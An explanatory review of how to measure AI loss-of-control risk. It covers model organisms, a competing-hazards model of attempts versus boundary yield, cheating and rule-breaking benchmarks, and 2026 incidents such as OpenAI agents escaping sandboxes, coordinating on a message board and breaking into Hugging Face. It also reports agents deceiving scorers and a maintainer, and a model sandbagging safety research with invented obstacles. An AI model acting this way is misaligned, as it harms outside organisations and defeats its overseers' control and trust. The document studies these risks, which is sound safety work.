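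OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, notes that models with higher scores in the test still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose between two models, but not to tell how often either would ignore a warning in practice.

### Does every stage of the modelling break down?

Without a trial, risk modellers could still multiply estimates for each step in the scenario. Carlucci and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". They object that loss of control lacks agreed steps, catastrophic precedents and mature tests of propensity. Events since then have weakened all three objections, some more than others.

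The lack of precedents has changed most, because there are now real cases of the scenario's early steps. There has still been no catastrophe, which is all that Carlucci and colleagues claimed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real outside systems during security tests. According to its September assessment, it later found a fourth and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a loose use of the term, but even a much shorter list would be a record of the first step.

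Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after these incidents when it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the September system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Calculating a rate from the incidents is harder, because the denominator should include only runs in which the agent could have got out. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny and meaningless number, since many of those runs presumably had no way to reach a real system.

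Companies could count those runs. Carlucci and colleagues say that estimating likelihood requires operational data that developers don't publish. Part of the problem is therefore a lack of disclosure, which regulators could address.

Researchers have made less progress towards agreeing on the steps. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. They measured 13 aspects of these factors with 29 sets of tasks, then multiplied the three factor scores to get an overall score. Across 13 models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with how often a model both completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor in simulated scenarios.

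This improves on listing warning signs one by one. But motive, capability and evasion are conditions that must all hold at the same time, whereas the links of a chain happen in order. The field also already had several such breakdowns, so the framework doesn't amount to agreement on one. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. Even that range assumes the models are independent, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Both sides of the comparison are also artificial tests. Huang and colleagues have shown that some tests predict others, but nobody has yet checked the score against real-world outcomes.

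Tests of propensity have improved, though not enough for this purpose. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the science of evaluating both propensities and capabilities as "nascent". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since set out a formal way to measure propensities separately from capabilities, but its examples are mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. More relevantly, OpenAI turned failures it had seen in a long-running model into tests, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests made it safer in real use.

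That result and the study of warnings both connect a test to behaviour outside it, which few propensity tests could do in 2025. But they do so only for rankings and improvements, and the multiplication requires an absolute probability. A test that is off by 10 points for one model and 37 for another can't provide one. Real events can replace the tests for the first link, so the claim that every stage breaks down is too strong there, but it still holds for the later links.

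### What researchers can still randomise

Researchers can't assign misalignment at random, but they can assign almost everything around the model, including its task, instructions, permissions and surroundings. These experiments are better than trials with people in one respect, because researchers can run a model from exactly the same state with and without a change. A volunteer who has already grown a virus can't do it again as a beginner. With enough runs, any difference in the model's results must come from the change.

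By adding the line about a benchmark, peralice ran an experiment of this kind that varied the instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes one in which OpenAI varied the task. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra was helping with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They wrote matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities work. The model met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

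Since the tasks were otherwise matched, the framing caused the gap, but the experiment doesn't establish why. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. Both explanations fit the results, but they have very different implications for loss of control.

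Ruan and colleagues found that several closed models schemed more when the monitor could see only their actions and not their reasoning, although people tend to expect monitoring to deter misbehaviour. Researchers can vary other parts of the surroundings, such as permissions, in the same way. They can also combine several changes in one factorial experiment, or apply a change partway through the record of a real run, which is called resampling.

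All of these experiments test a model with the dispositions it already has. They can show that a certain instruction or permission makes that model more likely to overstep, but not what would happen if the model were misaligned in a way that it isn't.

### Models that researchers misalign on purpose

Researchers study that by training models to have a fault. They call the results "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists breed to have a disease. They can then assign the fault as a treatment and use the original model as the control.

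The most relevant example is Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic made in 2026. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) describes how the company trained this Opus-class model in 80 environments that had previously allowed reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend. In later simulations, the model tried to leave its sandbox (a sealed-off test machine), attack simulated infrastructure, change its own reward and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests.

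A second control was the model before this training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the researchers' own post, reports that this earlier version never carried out an unauthorised attack. The researchers conclude that reward hacking is a plausible cause of the misalignment behind the real incidents. The before-and-after comparison supports this, but the later version had also had more training of every kind. A closer control would be the same starting version trained for just as long on repaired environments. There is also only one Hacker-Opus, which is a sample of one for judging what reward hacking does to models in general.

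How researchers put the fault in also seems to affect how far it spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares Hacker-Opus with a model that Owain Evans and colleagues trained to write insecure code in a 2025 experiment. That model became malicious in general, even choosing Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Hacker-Opus was no worse than the regular Opus on ethical questions unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A forecaster relying on the first experiment would therefore expect misalignment to turn up everywhere, rather than mainly in tasks with a score, as the second suggests.

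The main objection to model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, is that results from them could be wrong about a fault that arises by accident. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the training can damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended fault. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. The quality of the models' general conversation had fallen to 86% of its original level, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 47%. They then trained in the same rules by a different method, which largely repaired the damage. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, one tool for reading a model's internal states also became better at uncovering the rule.

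The results of a study of a damaged model can therefore be due to the damage. Wang and colleagues studied tools for inspecting models, not rates of misbehaviour, but there is no obvious reason why those rates would be unaffected. None of the 11 earlier studies they list had fully reported whether the altered models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

Hacker-Opus is less open to this objection than most, because its 80 environments came from Anthropic's own training and were not written to produce a misaligned model. But the mix was unnatural, because Anthropic picked all 80 for having allowed cheating, whereas its spring 2026 review of production environments found some kind of problem in more than 10% of them. The experiment shows what concentrated reward hacking can do to a capable model. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model like that, which is the number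 needed for a threat chain.

A model organism doesn't have to closely resemble a natural fault to be useful for checking the tests. When a model passes a test, researchers normally can't tell whether the model is safe or the test missed something. They knew that Hacker-Opus had a fault, and it would have passed a test made up only of ordinary ethical questions with no sign of a grader.

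## Can an AI's attempts be measured apart from what its surroundings allow?

One agent may stay inside its sandbox because it never tried to leave, and another because it tried and failed. A test that counts only escapes gives both the same score, although the second could get out as soon as someone misconfigures the sandbox.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers a way to separate an AI's attempts from what its surroundings allow, using a type of model from medical statistics. Researchers use competing-hazards models when a patient can die of several causes, since someone who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. Similarly, an agent that has finished its task can no longer break out while working on it.

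### How a run ends

Bouke treats a run as a series of up to K tries at a task. A try can end the run in three ways. The agent may complete the task within the limits its operator set. It may stop safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person. Or it may escape, meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside those limits. Otherwise the run continues, even if the agent attempted something forbidden and its surroundings blocked it.

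In this model, "escape" is a broad term that includes deleting a protected file. An escape is therefore an outcome for the first step in the chain, acting outside limits, and doesn't require the AI's weights to be moved.

Let s, g and e be the chances that a given try ends in completion, a safe stop or an escape, assuming that the run has lasted that long. The escape chance is a product of two others:

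e = a × b

The attempt rate, a, is the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits on a given try. The boundary yield, b, is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. If an agent oversteps on 2% of its tries and its surroundings let half of those attempts through, its chance of escape is 1% per try.

Let h be the total chance that a try ends the run, so h = s + g + e. If all these chances stay constant, the chance that the run has ended in an escape within K tries is:

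e/h × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The term in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended in any way by then, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

Suppose that two agents are each allowed ten tries, and that only completing the task or escaping can end a run early. For the first agent, each of these outcomes has a chance of 0.01 per try, so its chance of escaping during the run is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or 0.0915, which Bouke gives as 0.092. For the second agent, each has a chance of 0.10 per try, and its chance of escaping during the run is 0.446. A benchmark with a limit of ten tries would therefore make the second agent look about five times as dangerous as the first, although it is ten times as dangerous per try. With unlimited tries, both agents would escape half the time. An escape rate measured at a single limit isn't enough to determine which of these comparisons applies.

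The formula also shows why impossible tasks are risky. If the agent can't complete the task and never gives up, the run can only end in escape, so escape eventually becomes certain, however small e is. If e is 0.01 per try, the chance of escape reaches 63% after 100 tries. Halving the attempt rate lowers that to 39%, but the chance still climbs towards 100% with more tries. If the agent instead has a 4% chance per try of stopping safely, the chance of escape never exceeds 20%. Making an agent more willing to give up can therefore reduce the risk more than making it attempt escape less often.

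Running several agents raises the risk further. If ten agents each have a 9.15% chance of escaping and behave independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 62%. But copies of one model tend to act alike, so they probably aren't independent. Bouke points out that under dependence, the chance that at least one escapes could be anywhere from the chance for a single agent to the sum of the chances for all of them, or 9% to 92% in this case.

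Real agents' chances probably change from try to try, although it is convenient to assume they are constant. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein by itself and looked for a colleague's designs only after seven of its own had failed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. If the attempt rate grows as a run goes badly, figures from short runs will understate the risk in long ones. Bouke's general formula allows for changing chances, but researchers then have to estimate them separately for each try.

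### Why the split is useful

Testers can measure the boundary yield without knowing an AI's motives. They can instruct an agent to break out, or hire people to do a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems. For this factor, success when instructed (grade 2 evidence) is often good enough, as it was in the uplift trials.

Measuring the attempt rate requires observing uninstructed behaviour, and asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute. When Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas, it never chose the improper shortcut, but it then cheated in 103 of 120 impossible coding tasks.

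A good measurement of the boundary yield sets an upper limit on the chance of escape per try, even when the attempt rate is unknown. If at most one attempt in a thousand gets through, that chance can't exceed 0.001, even for an agent that attempts something forbidden on every try. Such an agent could still have a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 tries if nothing else ended the run, so a low yield is much more reassuring when somebody also limits the number of tries.

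Bouke warns that the split is "not a causal separation" into a property of the agent and a property of its environment. Multiplying the two numbers gives an exact result only when both come from the same circumstances. What an agent attempts depends on the tools it can see and on what has already failed, and the yield depends on which attempt it picks. A human tester would look for the weakest point in a network, but an agent might stumble on a different weak point that the tester never tried.

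Phan and colleagues found that how often a model attempts to cheat can depend heavily on the agent software it runs in. They counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so their figures are close to an attempt rate per run. When they moved Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own agent software to a general-purpose alternative, without changing the model's weights, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Most of the other five models changed much less, and GPT-6 Astra's average fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. So it isn't safe to multiply an attempt rate from one product by a boundary yield from another.

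The attempt rate also depends on two things: how often an agent notices an opportunity, and how often it acts on one it has noticed. Phan and colleagues compared two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with newer ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found. A weak model's low attempt rate may therefore be partly due to a lack of skill, which the next model may not share.

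### Changing one factor at a time

The cleanest experiment of this kind comes from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulated environment, each with a permitted solution. In some runs, a forbidden action also became available partway through, such as deleting messages when the task was only to sort them. Separately, they varied whether the agent could still see the prohibitions. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of what has happened so far, and in half of the runs the summary left the prohibitions out.

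They used "loss of control" loosely, to mean any run in which a forbidden action took effect, so blocked attempts didn't count. Each figure below comes from 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see its limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary omits the limits | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros don't measure the agents' inclinations, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. A follow-up in ten new settings is more informative. The forbidden action was always available and always worked, so the boundary yield was 1 and any change had to come from the attempt rate. When the limits were missing, 62% of 250 runs ended in a violation, compared with none of 250 when the limits were restored. Shortening the history was harmless in itself, since a summary that kept the limits also led to no violations in the four settings where Ying and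 colleagues tried it. In those settings, a summary without the limits led to violations in 87% of runs.

Adding urgency to the task had a small effect by comparison, raising the overall rate in the first experiment from 14.5% to 17.7%.

These results are good evidence that forgetting a rule leads agents to break it, but weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which would know the rule and break it anyway. The 9.33% figure is closer to that case, but in the ten later settings, no agent that could see its limits broke them, so the figure depends heavily on the task.

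*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed more of the conditions the model faced, though it studied cheating, not escapes. It took programming tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. A model could then pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On the version built from real software repositories, with directly conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time.

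Zhong and colleagues then let the models submit a flag asking for human intervention, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The original prompt had already told the models to stop if they found a flawed test, but the set-up kept returning failed submissions for another attempt, so a model that followed this instruction could not end the run.

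The drop may reflect a rise in g, the chance of a safe stop. Bouke finds this plausible but notes that a new option can change a model's whole approach, including how often it attempts to cheat. Zhong and colleagues did not score flags as a separate outcome, so we can't tell from their published rates whether the drop came from a rise in g or a change in approach.

The study's other changes correspond to other parts of the formula. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, mainly by removing the means to cheat, but it also hurt performance on honest tasks. Allowing several submissions instead of one, which amounts to raising K, increased average cheating from 33% to 38%. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%, presumably by making it more willing to cheat.

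Those are 2025 models, and newer ones vary widely. In similar but simpler tasks, Ozer and Nti found no cheating by Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them. They then added a short instruction that the written specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. This eliminated cheating in all 280 further runs, across seven models. The instruction both clarified the rule and gave permission to fail, so the experiment can't show which change worked. The result does suggest that some of the earlier cheating came from unclear priorities, since under the original prompt a solution would be accepted when all tests passed.

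### Counting attempts that fail

To estimate the boundary yield directly, researchers need to count attempts and effects in the same runs, as Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) appear to have done in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They had two older open models make transfers in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit, which the models were not supposed to get around by splitting payments. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs, and prohibited transfers took effect in 41% of runs.

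The 41% and 82% don't give a boundary yield, because they come from different versions of the bank. Yu and colleagues counted attempts in a version that blocked prohibited transfers, and effects in a version that let them through. Bouke treats the two figures as coming from the same runs, which would imply a boundary yield of one half. But every attempt should have worked in the second version, so the gap must have a cause other than blocking, such as the agent attempting fewer violations there or transfers failing for unrelated reasons. The experiment does show that a count of completed violations can miss many attempts.

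Bouke cites a smaller 2025 experiment by Ivanov that does fit the model. One AI model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so about 13% of the runs with an attempt led to an effect. Even this is a rate per run rather than per attempt, since an agent may have made several attempts in one run.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents can do with what they do when a rule forbids it. In each of its 30 hacking tasks, the agent had to retrieve a secret code that it could reach only by breaking a stated rule. In one task, it had to read a restricted helpdesk ticket without reassigning the ticket to itself. Eight models attempted every task with and without the rule. The runs without the rule measured capability, because the route to the code was then allowed.

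Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6, retrieving the code in 81% of runs without the rule, compared with 71%. Yet in runs with the rule, Opus 4.8 followed it 70% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 34%. Trinity followed the rule most often, at 87%, but it retrieved the code in only 12% of runs without the rule, so its high compliance may be due more to inability than to restraint.

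In 1,440 runs with a rule, Caldwell and colleagues found 558 violations. Checking only whether the agent submitted the code would have caught 227 of them. In another 46, the agent obtained the code by breaking the rule but didn't submit it, and in the remaining 285 it broke the rule without getting the code. An AI judge identified those 285, and some are probably false alarms, since an expert who reviewed 50 of the judge's positive verdicts agreed with 36. The tasks offered no permitted way to succeed, so the violation rates should be higher than in ordinary work.

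Logs of blocked actions are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports at least one blocked action in 675 of 2,051 coding runs under a strict security policy. Runs with at least one network denial averaged 10.5 of them. An agent repeatedly trying to download a missing software package could produce such a log, as could one trying to escape its environment. Bouke's definition counts both as out-of-scope attempts, regardless of intent. That is reasonable for estimating how often something goes wrong, but a high attempt rate under this definition is not in itself evidence of misalignment.

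### What existing evaluations leave out

Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for the information the model requires. Of these, 87 recorded either an effect outside the agent's limits or a violation of the task's rules. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a full, separate outcome, and 20 of those also recorded an effect or violation. Only 11 evaluations clearly separated blocked attempts from successful ones, and another 12 did so partially.

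Other omissions make the results hard to combine. The published results of 79 evaluations did not separate agents that had run out of tries from agents that had failed. The evaluations counted tries in 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and 90 were published without information on whether the agent knew how many tries it had. An agent that knows it is on its last try may behave differently, so a rate measured under one limit may not hold under another.

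None of the 102 recorded everything the model needs. The closest was *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), an experiment in which GPT-5.6 never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. It had fixed limits on the number of steps and, according to Bouke, recorded attempted as well as successful use of the tool, but it had no category for stopping.

Benchmarks from this autumn still tend to record either what an agent attempts or what it manages to do, but not both. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts attempts whether they succeed, fail or are blocked, and warns that the count doesn't establish that any succeeded. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), from November, counts only violations the agent carried out, excluding blocked ones. Bouke found a similar gap in 22 reports of real incidents, which rarely mention failed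 attempts.

The audit has weaknesses. Bouke is the sole author, one auditor extracted the original data, and the questions favour what Bouke's own model requires. A second person independently checked a sample of 30 evaluations and agreed with the first on only about three-quarters of the answers about whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts. If an evaluation didn't address that question, the answer was recorded as "no". Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original papers, including all 26 that had released step-by-step records. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but none of those 26 would have met all the conditions even if every doubtful answer had been resolved in the evaluations' favour.

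## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In 2026, agents from several developers acted on real systems that nobody had asked them to touch. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

There are two detailed accounts of this case. OpenAI published a technical report on its own investigation. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

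### Warning signs from May

On 8 May, OpenAI was training a model on a spreadsheet task that required files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which accidentally made the task impossible. It kept looking for a way around the block and tried to use an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, but failed. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the same service asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own, and the service became a message board.

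By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Staff traced the alarm to agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

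The agents already had administrator control of the service by then, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

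### The attack on Hugging Face

The new ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters against hacking.

Each agent had to retrieve a secret code from a piece of software by exploiting one particular flaw. The benchmark's developers unintentionally included targets where this was impossible, because the flaw didn't give access to the secret code. They estimate that these make up 30% to 40% of the targets.

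Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them noticed traces of other agents and set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on it by 13 July, and over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others. Some acted as recruiters, persuading agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that might help the group but would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The agents also tried to mislead the automated scorer about how they had obtained their answers.

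The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

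The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents joined anyway because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check that the agents were trying to get past.

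Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after an alarm about something else. Agents running a different internal model had found material left behind by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. Agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

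OpenAI then removed the accounts the agents had created, and by 29 July it had shut down every version of the research model that it had identified. So people could still stop these agents, but for most of July nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion.

The two accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the data for the outside investigation, set its dates and could redact non-public information. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out deception by it. The break-in itself is better supported than the explanation of why agents joined, because Hugging Face had found the same stolen credentials and traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

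### How much the impossible tasks explain

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The best evidence about the impossible tasks comes from its report. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Bouke, whose audit of evaluations also covered incident reports, turns these figures into a ratio. Suppose that agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 of them came from the 198 that no model had solved, and seven came from the other 700:

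93 ÷ 198 = 47%  
7 ÷ 700 = 1%

A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. The number of tasks discussed cancels out of this ratio. Rounding in the 93% alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51, and the calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

Even without knowing how many tasks the agents discussed, the figures limit how many of those tasks a model had ever solved. If all 198 never-solved tasks came up, the total was still at most about 213, which leaves at most 15 solved tasks. At least 97% of the solved tasks therefore never appeared on the board.

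The 47-fold ratio is based on tasks, and a task counts once whether one agent or a hundred discussed it, so the ratio doesn't mean that an impossible task makes an agent 47 times as likely to break the rules. Agents with impossible tasks also keep going after others have finished and left, which gives them more time to come across the board. If agents on the never-solved tasks worked ten times as long, the extra time could account for up to a tenfold difference, leaving about a fivefold one to explain. OpenAI did find that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Bouke reads its chart as showing that participation rose from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest.

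The tasks that models never solved are also a different set from the impossible ones. If 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible, as the benchmark's developers estimate, then roughly 270 to 360 tasks are impossible, and models have "solved" some of them, presumably by an unintended route, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the route. Agents given those tasks may not have needed the board because they could already pass.

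Nobody assigned agents to possible and impossible versions of the same task, so difficulty could also be part of the explanation. The ratio compares two groups without giving the risk in either. The closest figure to an absolute rate is the share of agents involved, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands, or at most 6%. But those agents recruited and instructed each other, so they are closer to one event with many participants than to 1,200 separate decisions to break the rules.

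### Cases at other organisations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Again, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

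In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the cases.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from a sandbox. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, since it had not expected that to be necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, which fits the explanation that impossible tasks push agents to break rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the behaviour can't require an impossible task.

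In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities for several developers. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed that one target was a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In the other cases, the model found other companies' credentials through web searches and used them. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that the model was not supposed to have internet access. Google says the three companies suffered no harm and does not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

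A similar case involved Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) quotes a company statement that a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Irregular says this was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* traces the Meta case, incidents at Anthropic and a separate OpenAI incident to this one firm's test environment. These cases are therefore closer to one failure than to several when estimating how often test networks fail. They are better evidence about the models, because systems from different developers used the same opening to reach real systems. The list may be incomplete. Only the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were public when The Record published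 *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, and Google's case emerged later.

Much less is public about the last two cases. Bouke lists an incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, went beyond its permitted limits during a benchmark because of a misconfigured environment. Its task was possible within the rules, so an impossible task can't explain this case either.

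The other is an alleged intrusion by an OpenAI agent into an Australian government statistics portal during an evaluation on 18 June. According to Bouke, OpenAI detected it on 11 August, 54 days later, and the public heard about it on 24 September. Bouke counts it as a real effect, but cites a news article headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". The case shouldn't carry much weight while the facts are disputed.

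| Case | How the agents reached the internet | Was the task possible within the rules? | Did they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They broke through the controls | Often not | No |
| AISI | Testers had allowed it | Yes in some runs, and it looked impossible in others | No |
| Gemini | Testers left it open by mistake | Not reported | Yes, in all three intrusions |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Testers left it open by mistake | Not reported | Not reported |
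| Kimi K3 | Misconfigured environment | Yes | Not reported |
| Australian portal (disputed) | Open connection | Not reported | Not reported |

### Which models stopped

Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised that it had reached a real company. Bouke notes that one of Anthropic's research models also ended its attack when it learned that the machine it had entered was unrelated to its challenge, and that another Anthropic model repeatedly tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work.

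Stopping at that point limits the damage, but the agent has already entered someone else's system, so in the model from the previous section this counts as an escape and not a safe stop. Stopping is still useful evidence about propensity, because an agent that withdraws when it learns the target is real was probably mistaken about where it was. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not making that mistake, since they had identified the company and recognised that it was out of scope. AISI's agents fall somewhere between these cases, because AISI can't yet tell when they understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

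The name collision also makes Google's case weaker evidence that a model will attack outsiders without being told to, because Irregular had told Gemini to target a company with that name. The two intrusions that used other companies' credentials are better evidence, since nothing in the reported instructions directed the models to those companies.

### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke collected 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026, including only those reported by the developer, the tester or a public body. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. The only one from ordinary deployment was the deletion of a company's production database in July 2025.

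In 20 of the 22 cases in the audit, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were designed experiments in which the effect stayed inside a sandbox. Developers mostly report attempts that worked, so this doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeed. The agents' surroundings were similar across the cases, and 19 of the 22 had an open route to the internet. Seven cases involved several agents, and in all seven the agents shared information through an improvised channel that their environment was not meant to provide.

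The audit is weaker on causes. Bouke classes the task as impossible within the rules in six incidents and can't tell in nine. One of the six is the AISI case, although AISI says the agents were wrong to think their challenge had no permitted solution. A second person also classified all 22 reports, and the two agreed only 55% of the time on whether the task was possible. In most disagreements, one inferred an answer and the other put "unknown". They agreed more often on whether the agent stopped (77%) and whether several agents worked together (86%).

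The single case from deployment is also hard to interpret. Agents may rarely overstep in ordinary use, or most cases may go unreported. Developers keep full records of their own tests and searched them because of the 2026 incidents, but a customer whose agent does something odd may never report it. Requiring an official report would then exclude most cases from ordinary use.

### What the incidents establish

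Before 2026, the evidence that an agent would break out of a test environment and enter other organisations' systems came mainly from constructed tests. Both steps now have field outcomes at grade 4 (during testing or training). The Hugging Face case is by far the best evidence for breaking out, because the agents defeated controls, while Irregular's and AISI's agents already had a connection. For entering other organisations' systems, there are four cases from Anthropic and others from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

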